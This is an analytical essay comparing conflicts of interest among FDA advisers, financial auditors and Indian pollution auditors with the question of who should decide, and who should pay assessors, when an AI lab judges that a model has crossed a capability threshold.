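Before deciding whether to approve some drugs, the FDA asks a committee of outside experts to vote on the evidence. Many of these experts have worked for drug companies. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. If half of the members without ties voted for a drug, about 60% of those tied only to its maker would do so.

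The type of tie mattered too. Compared with members who had no ties, those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds of supporting it, enough to raise a 50% chance of support to about 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors had only 1.16 times the odds, a difference that could easily be chance. Two earlier studies had found no significant link between ties and votes, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014). Pham-Kanter had much more data and separated exclusive ties from other ties. Pooling them could have hidden the effect in the earlier studies.

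These correlations may arise because companies invite experts who already like their drugs onto their boards. Murrie's team ruled out this kind of selection among forensic experts by randomly assigning them to sides, but nobody randomly assigns scientists to drug companies.

In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a consistent but weak link between conflicts of interest, as the FDA narrowly defines them, and committee members' votes for approval. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than their financial interests did.

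Cooper and Golec also found that after Congress in effect excluded committee members with conflicts of interest, the average expertise of members dropped sharply and votes for approval went up. The reform's supporters would have expected approval votes to go down. The people who know most about a drug have often worked with its maker, so excluding them removes expertise. AI evaluation may have the same problem, because the people who know most about a model usually work at the lab that built it.

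Such rules also miss some ties to industry. Kanter and Mankowitz point out that the FDA has paid less attention to committee members who represent patients and consumers, some of whom are active in groups that drug companies fund (*Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, 2026).

### How close is the parallel with AI labs?

A drug maker can argue for a REMS, but the FDA decides whether to impose or remove it, whereas an AI lab makes both decisions about its own restricted tier. Jazz's reversal is the closest these cases come to a biased safety verdict, and Jazz was arguing its side of a dispute with a regulator. We can't tell from the FDA's memorandum whether Jazz's own safety staff changed their minds or the company just argued for what suited it. That difference matters a great deal at a lab, because the lab bases its decision on its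 staff's view.

The drug makers also had far more to gain than AI labs do. Keeping generics out protected the price of every dose they sold, without turning away patients who qualified for the drug. A lab's restricted tier doesn't stop competitors from building similar models. The closest parallel is distillation, where a company copies a model by training on its answers, which it needs much as a generic maker needs samples. But the law encouraged generic makers, while Anthropic's terms forbid such copying.

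If labs behaved like Celgene and Jazz, they would start from a real danger and insist that only their own customer checks, monitoring or tools could control it. They would also ask anyone proposing a looser arrangement to prove that it was equally safe. Counting threshold decisions would not reveal this bias, because a lab might judge a model's abilities correctly and still keep the restriction tighter than the danger required.

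Even with a regulator in charge, more than four years passed between the FDA's conclusion that Xyrem didn't need a single pharmacy and its decision to let generic makers use several. The agency could at least compare Jazz's claims in 2014 with the proposal the company had sent it in 2009. Outsiders can make that comparison for an AI lab only if the lab publishes its reasons for a restriction when imposing it.

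## Did selling other services to audited firms weaken auditors' judgement?

Selling other services probably weakened auditors' judgement in some cases, but researchers have never agreed on how often. Most studies of the consulting fees companies were already paying their auditors found little effect on the auditors' verdicts. The prospect of winning more consulting work seems to have done more harm. The best causal evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a trial with pollution auditors in India, where false reports fell by about 80% after factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors and other experts began checking the work.

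### A verdict much like a threshold decision

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside accounting firm examines them and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances under the accounting rules. The company pays for this audit, much as a bond issuer pays for its rating. Before 2002, US accounting firms could also sell the same client a wide range of non-audit services, such as tax advice, consulting and computer systems. An auditor who reported problems therefore risked losing the income from those services as well as the audit fee.

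Auditors approve most accounts, which leaves researchers little to compare, so many study the going-concern warning instead. An auditor adds this warning when there is substantial doubt that the company will survive the coming year. The auditor must either give the warning or not, even though financial trouble comes in degrees and no formula defines how much doubt is "substantial". The warning can also hurt the client badly, because lenders and suppliers who read it may stop doing business with the company.

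A lab's executives face a similar choice when a model's results fall near a capability threshold and declaring that the model crossed it would delay the launch. But auditors get clearer feedback, because if a company goes bankrupt without a warning from its auditor, everyone can see that the auditor missed the danger or kept quiet about it.

### What the fee records show

US companies began publishing what they paid their auditors for each kind of work in 2001. *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used disclosures filed between February and June 2001 to examine whether nonaudit fees were related to signs that managers had manipulated reported profits.

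One sign was a profit that just met or narrowly beat stock analysts' forecasts. Another was large "discretionary accruals". Accruals are the gap between a company's profit and the cash it has received, for instance because it counts a sale before the customer pays. Researchers estimate the normal gap for a company of that kind and treat the rest as the managers' choice. Companies that paid more for non-audit services showed more of both signs, while those that paid more for the audit itself showed less. But non-audit fees were not linked to whether companies met other profit targets.

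MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that companies with larger non-audit fees than expected tended to do worse on the stock market than their peers on the day the fees came out. The researchers called this only "modest evidence" that investors saw a risk.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, challenged all three findings. Their results on accruals changed once they allowed for companies' performance, since a company doing unusually well or badly can have odd accruals for innocent reasons. They found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts, and their stock market results also differed. The accruals finding is weak evidence of biased auditing because it depends so much on how researchers define normal accruals.

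Going-concern warnings are closer to a threshold decision, and the early results on them were also reassuring. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between non-audit fees and how readily auditors gave the warning. The result held for unexpectedly high fees, and after they accounted for the possibility that fees and warnings could influence each other. They thought auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also found no link with non-audit fees among struggling US manufacturers, though companies with higher audit fees were more likely to get a warning.

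Other studies suggest that selling other services did weaken auditors' judgement. *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, by Biswas, Griffin and Lont, used a method meant to reduce measurement error and found that higher non-audit fees led to fewer warnings in the years around 2002. Companies also had to correct their published accounts more often in that period. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors in Australia gave fewer warnings to distressed clients that paid them more for other services.

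Fewer warnings don't necessarily mean that auditors' judgement was weaker. Accountants have long argued that consulting teaches them about a client, so they may have good reason to think a struggling client will survive. Researchers can test this by checking which clients later failed, just as defaults were used to test the Indian credit ratings.

### Fees the auditor hopes to earn

Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Non-audit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, argued that researchers should look at what clients might buy in the future, rather than at what they were already paying, as most studies had done. Audit partners in the 1990s were under pressure to increase sales of other services, and a client that bought little but might soon buy more was a better prospect than one that already bought a great deal.

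They therefore studied clients that bought relatively few non-audit services at the time of the audit and increased their purchases later. Before the law changed in 2002, audit quality tended to be lower when clients went on to buy more of these services, and this pattern was particularly strong at companies with powerful reasons to manipulate their profits. A 2015 summary of the research, *Does Selling Non-Audit Services Impair Auditor Independence?*, explains that the prospect of new revenue would be most likely to compromise an auditor.

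One weakness of the study is that it uses the fees clients eventually paid as a proxy for the fees the partner expected at the time. A fast-growing company might have accounts that are hard to audit and also need more consulting a year later, even if the auditor did it no favours.

Even so, this is the closest match in the audit research to an AI lab with a restricted tier. Executives deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold may be thinking about what a tier could earn in three years, so a study of Glasswing's current sales might wrongly conclude that the tier was too small to influence them. The tier's value, *T* in the earlier illustration, should therefore include those expected sales.

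### Why fee studies struggle to show cause

Companies choose how much consulting to buy, and the reasons for that choice can affect their accounts. A company going through a merger, for example, needs more advice and has accounts that are harder to judge. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure.

If consulting teaches auditors about the client but also makes them more lenient, the benefit and harm could roughly cancel out on average, even though some verdicts are biased. In a theoretical paper described by the European Accounting Association, a company can use the promise of extra work to reward its auditor for effort, so a link between non-audit services and audit results is not necessarily a sign of bias.

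The usual measures of audit quality, such as accruals and going-concern warnings, are also crude. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that studies using them found no effect because the measures are too weak to detect one. These measures also miss cases where an auditor avoids an awkward verdict by not looking very hard.

Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015), in *Audit Firm Tenure, Non‐Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality*, measured audit quality more directly, using assessments made inside the profession. They found no link, on average, between non-audit fees and quality. The length of the auditor's relationship with the client mattered more. First-year audits scored worse, but quality soon improved, then declined again when an auditor had served a private client for a very long time.

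A review of four decades of research, *Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?*, found "no smoking gun" linking nonaudit services to failed audits. It also noted that shares were worth significantly less at companies that paid their auditors large sums for other work. The research makes it unlikely that consulting corrupted most audits, but can't rule out serious bias in a few important ones.

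It also doesn't test the more basic conflict, which is that the client chooses and pays the auditor. Clients paid for the audit whether or not they bought consulting, so comparing high consulting fees with low ones can't show how auditors would behave if someone else chose and paid them.

### The trial in Gujarat

Researchers tested that in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already limited how many factories a team could audit and for how many years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence.

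These safeguards weren't working. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half under new rules:

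- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

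Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories under the old rules, without their auditors expecting it. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked soot and dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
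| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the rechecked readings were over it. The auditors had apparently picked numbers just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), which were low enough to pass without looking suspicious. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit.

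Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change.

Factories under the new rules responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the four economists' research network, J-PAL, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution. That slightly overstates the result, since nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and the change in air pollution could easily be chance. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme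 readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts in pollution. Accurate reports changed behaviour where the regulator was ready to act on them, and the worst polluters had the most to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

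The trial can't show which of the new rules produced the effect, since factories got all of them together. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution had been falling gradually at factories under the new rules, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could take higher pay without doing better audits, and checks do less good if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to win work. They also warn that the results might fade if the people rechecking the audits started colluding with the auditors.

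The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that any independent audit would have beaten it, and that showing this did not require an expensive trial. The objection is fair about the size of the effect. A global accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a small pollution auditor charging less than the cost of its tests, so the same reform would probably achieve less at the accounting firm. Many of the Gujarat auditors also seem to have invented readings. The trial is therefore better evidence about deliberate dishonesty than about sincere people whose judgement is biased towards the side that employs them, as it was for participants in the bargaining experiments.

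The regulator approved the changes in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funded the research. Software now assigns auditors across the state, so neither factories nor officials can pick them. Factories still pay the auditors, but the fee is fixed.

### What Congress banned after Enron

Long before this evidence was available, accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom had led the US Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars auditors from selling certain services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems, to the public companies they audit. Each company's audit committee, a group of its directors, must approve other services in advance.

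Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando point out that little research supported the ban. Earlier studies had found little evidence that markets valued information about how much auditors depended on their clients for consulting fees. But Congress could justify acting even if the average audit wasn't biased, because a few failures at companies the size of Enron can do enormous damage. Studies of averages are bad at detecting such rare failures.

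It is hard to say how much the bans achieved, because the same law put auditors under a new oversight body and any later improvement could have come from closer supervision. The bans also made research harder. Anandarajan, Kleinman and Palmon, in *Is non-audit services a suitable proxy for auditor independence*, question whether non-audit fees are still a useful measure of independence now that the law restricts what auditors can sell.

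Congress left in place the main arrangement, in which companies pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it.

### Britain's wall inside the firm

Britain tried to separate auditing from firms' other services without breaking up the firms. In 2019 its competition authority criticised the fact that firms that mainly sold other services carried out most large audits. The audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), then agreed principles for the separation with Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the "Big Four". *What is Operational Separation?* (2026), by CPIA, a British body that studies audit policy, explains how the principles work.

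Each firm keeps its name and its consultants, but runs its audit practice almost as a separate business. A board with a majority of independent members oversees the practice, which must earn at least 75% of its revenue from audit and closely related work. If auditors need a tax specialist from elsewhere in the firm, they pay a market price. Neither side may subsidise the other for long, and the firm can't reward auditors for passing sales to the consultants.

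The four firms finished the change in 2024, as ICAEW's *Big Four firms conclude operational separation transition* (2024) reported. They did so voluntarily. The government had planned a bill that would let a new regulator impose the split and, as a reserve power, break the firms up fully, but it dropped the bill in January 2026.

Audits have improved over the same period. FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2025* (2025) dates the improvement from 2018 and describes the separation as a welcome effort by the firms. Among the six largest firms, the share of inspected audits that needed no more than limited improvements stayed near 75% from 2021/22 to 2023/24. It then rose to 86% before falling to 83% in 2025/26, according to FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). Each of the Big Four scored at least 89% in both of the last two years.

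The timing is consistent with separation having helped, and the FRC credits it with better audits and a clearer focus on audit culture. But firms also adopted new quality standards, spent more on reviewing audits in progress and faced tougher supervision. The two other large firms, BDO and Forvis Mazars, didn't have to separate, so they provide a rough comparison. BDO scored only 50% in both years, while Forvis Mazars improved over five years. Some smaller firms have voluntarily adopted parts of the separation scheme, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

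CPIA concedes that it is hard to tell which improvements came from separation. Its favourable verdict relies mainly on what the firms and the independent members of their audit boards said, and both have reason to think well of their own work. Some of those board members did warn against overstating their influence.

The inspections also found problems that separation hasn't fixed. In 2025/26 inspectors found problems in 49% of the audits where they examined how a company had written down the value of its assets, slightly more than the year before. Usually, the auditors hadn't properly tested or challenged managers' assumptions. When audit firms investigated the causes of poor audits, they listed confirmation bias and familiarity among them. Separating auditors from consultants does little to reduce either, because the audited company is still the auditors' client.

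Inspectors also found faults in ethics and independence in 36% of the audits they checked for this, down from 53%, though the 36% represents only five findings, including at EY and PwC. The FRC judged all four firms materially compliant with the separation principles, but is now testing a lighter system in which it fully examines two firms a year and the other two confirm their own compliance.

France requires some companies to have two auditors. *Mandated joint audits* (2026) finds that the higher fees there are associated with lower audit risk, and that the auditors' readiness to give going-concern warnings also suggests better audits. That readiness is an imperfect sign of quality, though, because an auditor can warn too often.

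### What carries over to labs

The Gujarat result supports having someone else repeat a random sample of a lab's own tests, though this would be harder to do well with AI than with pollution. Two people can measure a factory's pollution ten days apart with the same equipment, but two competent teams may get different results from the same AI model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. When the question is whether AI has doubled the pace of research, there may be no measurement to repeat. Much of the benefit in Gujarat also depended on the regulator's power to close a factory.

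Britain's approach suits labs in one respect, because it lets auditors keep using their firm's specialists, and a lab's assessors also need its engineers. But an audit practice can support itself, because companies have to buy audits. CPIA reports that some audit practices are doing better financially than the rest of their firms. Nobody buys a threshold decision, so a lab's assessment team would have to be funded by the business whose products it judges. Britain's rules forbid that kind of lasting subsidy between auditors and consultants.

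Rechecks of a lab's threshold decisions would also have to catch bias in both directions. Unlike a struggling company, a lab may welcome bad news, because a finding that its model has crossed a capability threshold can justify profitable restrictions. The rechecks can catch both kinds of bias only if the people doing them don't share the lab's interest in the result.

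## Who should decide that a threshold is crossed, and who should pay the assessors?

A lab's own experts should assess its models, because they know them best. But people with no stake in the lab's sales should decide close cases, and the lab should not choose or pay the outsiders who check the evidence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI works this way yet, though Anthropic accepts much of the argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) favours eventually having third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

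If someone with no stake in a tier decides whether a threshold has been crossed, this can stop the tier's income from affecting how much evidence is required. Correcting a biased estimate, however, requires different tests or different assessors.

### A decision-maker with nothing to sell

A lab could give threshold decisions to an officer who has no sales duties, owns no shares in the company and earns a fixed salary. The board would appoint this officer and have to approve any dismissal. Since the officer would earn the same whatever they decided, income from a restricted tier would give them no personal reason to ask for more or less evidence.

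At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and both are far from independent. Anthropic's share prospectus gives 50.1% of the general shareholder votes to a company whose first members are the seven co-founders, including these two. An executive with $100 million in shares gains or loses $1 million whenever the price moves by 1%, so shares probably create a stronger interest than a restricted tier does. At OpenAI, the chief executive, who also runs the business, makes the final decision.

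The evidence that this change would help is modest. In the experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents, those paid a flat fee still favoured their clients. An officer without shares would still work for the lab, alongside the people whose launch was at stake. The surveillance analysts at the credit rating agency had less reason to please the banks and used better assumptions, but they didn't change the ratings. An independent officer would need the authority those analysts lacked.

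The main difficulty is recruitment. AI labs pay senior staff largely in shares, so a lab would have to pay the officer a very large salary or find someone willing to earn less. Alternatively, an existing expert could sell all their shares in the lab on taking the job and put the money in a fund that doesn't own any. Another employee could take over the Responsible Scaling Officer's current task of checking contracts against the safety policy. These changes are cheap enough to be worth making even if they remove only a little bias.

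### Fixing the tests before the results

A lab has less freedom to pick convenient evidence if it decides in advance which tests count, what score matters and how hard staff must try to draw out a model's abilities. It could file this plan with an outsider before testing starts, much as medical researchers register a trial before they know the result. This guards against a biased estimate, whoever makes the decision. The forensic experts described earlier were less biased when they used a scale that required less judgment.

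Anthropic's board used to approve the tests in advance. The company stopped this in 2024, arguing that predefined tests can miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Its review of the policy's first year somewhat supports this argument. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving them, and had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones it thought better. Both decisions may well have been sensible, but a biased lab could also say it was improving its tests.

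A lab can keep most of the benefit by allowing changes but recording them. Staff who think of a better test halfway through would write down their reasons before running it, and the lab would publish the results of both tests. This requires some extra testing, but nobody has to rely on a test they know is out of date.

A lab can still reword the threshold even if its tests are fixed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes minimum thresholds for all companies, with a shared way of measuring them. A company could set stricter thresholds for itself but not looser ones. For cyberattacks, an assessor would multiply the number of attempted attacks a year by each attempt's chance of success and the damage per successful attack, then subtract the damage expected without AI. The result also depends on an exposure factor for who can use the model, which is 1 for public access and lower for vetted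 access.

Suppose a model would add $2 billion of damage a year if anyone could use it. With an exposure factor of 0.2 for vetted customers, restricted access would reduce that to $400 million. The paper's numbers are its researchers' assumptions, and the researchers concede that the evidence is weakest on how much different kinds of access reduce harm. For biology, they found too little evidence to propose a number. A lab that sells restricted access would want a low factor for vetted customers, so someone else should set it.

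### What can Anthropic's trustees stop?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could take over the close decisions. Anthropic describes the Trust as having five independent, financially disinterested members. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors. Since the trustees have no financial stake, neither the share price nor a tier's income should affect how much evidence they require.

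Under Anthropic's safety policy, the trustees can currently block a threshold decision directly only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous. They hear about other threshold decisions afterwards, and their shares carry no general vote. This is less power than some press coverage suggests. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language article from the Wall Street Journal, reported that the Trust chooses four of the seven directors and can stop company decisions.

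The trustees therefore have to work mainly through the board, but they were without their majority there this autumn. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, pointed out in October that one of the four board seats the Trust fills was vacant. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, so the chief executive, who breaks ties, would have decided any disagreement between the two groups about a model.

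The founders may also be able to override the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting them do so together with employees. In the company charter that applied before the share sale, loops found no way for shareholders to override the Trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic. The Trust may have to stop a launch, and short terms and a private agreement make it poorly suited to doing so.

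Expertise is another difficulty. The prospectus lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of knowledge, but Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. People with that background can judge whether staff worked carefully, but they would need technical staff who report to them and not to the lab's chief executive to judge whether AI has doubled the pace of research.

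OpenAI's closest equivalent is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. Under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted in October 2025, the committee can require extra safeguards or stop a release. But the Foundation held about a quarter of the company's shares after that year's restructuring, so it gains financially when OpenAI's value rises, even if the committee's members own no shares themselves.

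Either body could approve close verdicts before they take effect, and it would not need to review every routine release. A verdict would count as close if the lab's assessors or an outside reviewer called it uncertain. The lab would apply the stricter safeguards while it waited, and the body would have to decide within a few weeks.

### Outside reviewers and what they can publish

Outside reviewers can correct a biased estimate if they see the same evidence as the lab's staff and don't share the staff's interests. Under Anthropic's rules for formal reviews of its risk reports, a reviewing organisation "may not have a financial interest in Anthropic". The same rule covers the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation. They also can't have family or romantic ties to anyone at Anthropic, or live with an employee. To guard against flattery, Anthropic also says it should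 avoid teams that would have no income or standing without work from AI companies. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

Formal reviewers see almost the whole report, because Anthropic can withhold material from them only for legal reasons. They can't publish confidential information, but they can criticise the company, and they must comment on whether its redactions are justified.

These rules are good, but the review may seldom happen. Anthropic must commission one only if the Trust requests it, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that the company itself has judged to be over the research threshold. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of models it expects to build, so it is unclear whether that condition applies. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. If Anthropic decides that no model in it is over the threshold, the declaration will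 not have triggered a compulsory review, and it will be up to the trustees to ask for one.

The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year is no substitute, because it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the two designated executives received and signed the report, but would have no reason to check whether their decision was correct.

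Voluntary arrangements have gone further than the policy requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. It added that evaluators should neither hold shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that it can require redactions.

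Both accounts are right, because in November METR published its main conclusions freely but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. METR could at least publish a table showing which important evidence it was able to discuss and which it was not. Some redactions are necessary, since a full account of how a lab speeds up its research would help its competitors do the same. But a lab also has a commercial interest in what gets redacted. The trustees, or an outside arbiter bound to secrecy, could settle disputed passages without much difficulty.

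*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that outsiders should have a larger role in checking AI systems. Developers can't ensure safety by testing their own systems, it says, because commercial pressure leads them to design tests that confirm a product is ready to launch rather than find as many faults as possible. It cites aviation, drugs and auditing as industries that require independent checks.

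They are right about the incentive, but the precedents are less clear-cut than they suggest. Companies still pay their own auditors. In aviation, the US regulator lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, partly because they know the aircraft best. It did so with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Like AI evaluators, regulators have found that much of the expertise they need is inside the company they are checking.

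Placing outsiders inside a lab is a reasonable response because they can follow a model through training, question the engineers and learn what the test results leave out. But access alone isn't enough, as Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out in comments reported by EconoTimes. Evaluators also need expertise and tests that other people can repeat.

But labs grant this access voluntarily, so an evaluator that embarrasses one risks losing it. METR has no shares in Anthropic, but its work would suffer badly if the leading labs shut it out. Anthropic and other companies promised to work with independent evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but that promise doesn't protect any particular evaluator. A fixed term of several years that the lab couldn't end because of an unwelcome finding would protect evaluators better.

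### Where evaluators get their money

METR has relied on donations and has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it doesn't need a lab's fees, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Donors to such a group are often worried about AI, which could bias it towards finding danger. METR has shown little sign of this so far, since it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

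Donations may not pay for enough evaluators, and companies have begun to spend much larger sums. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

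Accenture has many other sources of income, so it could survive losing Anthropic's goodwill more easily than a small specialist could. But it also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a harsh verdict on a leading model could hurt demand for its other services. The accounting firms that sold consulting were in a similar position. The hope of future work may influence a firm more than the work it already has.

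A levy would let labs fund assessors without choosing them. Anthropic's $1 billion, spent evenly over five years, would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Every leading lab could pay a similar share into a common fund, which would hire the assessors. A fixed fee would give an assessor no reason to favour either verdict. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became far more honest under rules that included a central fund, though those rules also included random assignment and rechecks.

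### A board to assign the assessors

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to stop banks from choosing who rated their complex securities. The amendment, by Senator Al Franken, would have created a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with investors' representatives in the majority, to assign an agency to give each new security its first rating. The board could have chosen agencies at random or by their record of accuracy, for example. The bank would still have paid, but no agency could have won the job by promising a better rating.

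The final Dodd-Frank Act dropped the board and required the SEC to study the problem and decide whether such a system was needed. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following year, but it never set up the board. Critics had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve their methods, and that investors would mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement.

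Both objections would apply to a board for AI assessors, though the board could answer the first objection by giving more work to assessors whose findings held up. A more practical problem is the shortage of assessors. Anthropic names METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as its evaluators, and OpenAI's pilot has four organisations. Random assignment would make little difference if only two groups could do the job, and each lab would worry that an assessor might carry its secrets to a competitor.

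At first, the board could choose and pay reviewers only for close decisions. A lab could object to a reviewer over security or a conflict of interest, but could not propose its own candidate. This would remove the pressure on reviewers to please the lab to win their next contract, a problem that rules against owning shares don't address.

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test advanced models with taxpayer funding, so neither needs fees from labs. They can also examine dangers that private evaluators can't. OpenAI points out, for instance, that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The British institute's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 gave outsiders independent evidence of what those models could do.

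These bodies have largely relied on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, so, like METR, they depend on the labs. They also answer to governments that have their own interests. The US centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which lifted the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A lab might hesitate to show a weakness to testers whose department could shut its product down. US government bodies also buy restricted access, some of it at half price, and may want that access to continue. Government testers are therefore more useful as one of several assessors than as the only one.

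### What the law requires

California and New York law requires labs to explain how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. The European code goes further, but all three leave the threshold decision to the company. This is partly because labs' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for these rules, as GovAI notes.

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds and how they use third parties. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

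SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption is fair, but the ban does little about sincere bias because an executive who honestly reads ambiguous evidence in the company's favour has probably not broken the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with the governor brought it close to California's approach, so it also relies on disclosure.

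The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories must test their riskiest models and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. They can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. The company chooses the evaluator. The AI Act also lets the European Commission, whose enforcement powers began in August 2026, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

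Under OpenAI's governance framework, the company "may solicit" outside help. That wording fits California's law better than Europe's. OpenAI may still meet the European duty in practice, but its framework doesn't make clear that outside evaluation is supposed to happen unless an exception applies.

### One close call under two procedures

Anthropic's August 2026 decision about its research threshold shows what separation could change. Its staff's central estimate was that AI progress had sped up by slightly less than the factor of 2 the threshold requires. The table compares what happened with a procedure that combines the separations above.

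| Stage | What happened | With separate roles |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Anthropic revised it on 8 July, a week before the report's cut-off date | The new wording applies only from the next report |
| Measuring | Staff chose the evidence and how to weigh it | Staff follow a plan lodged with an outsider months earlier |
| Estimating | Staff produced the estimate that the executives used | Two teams chosen by an assignment board also make estimates, before seeing the staff's |
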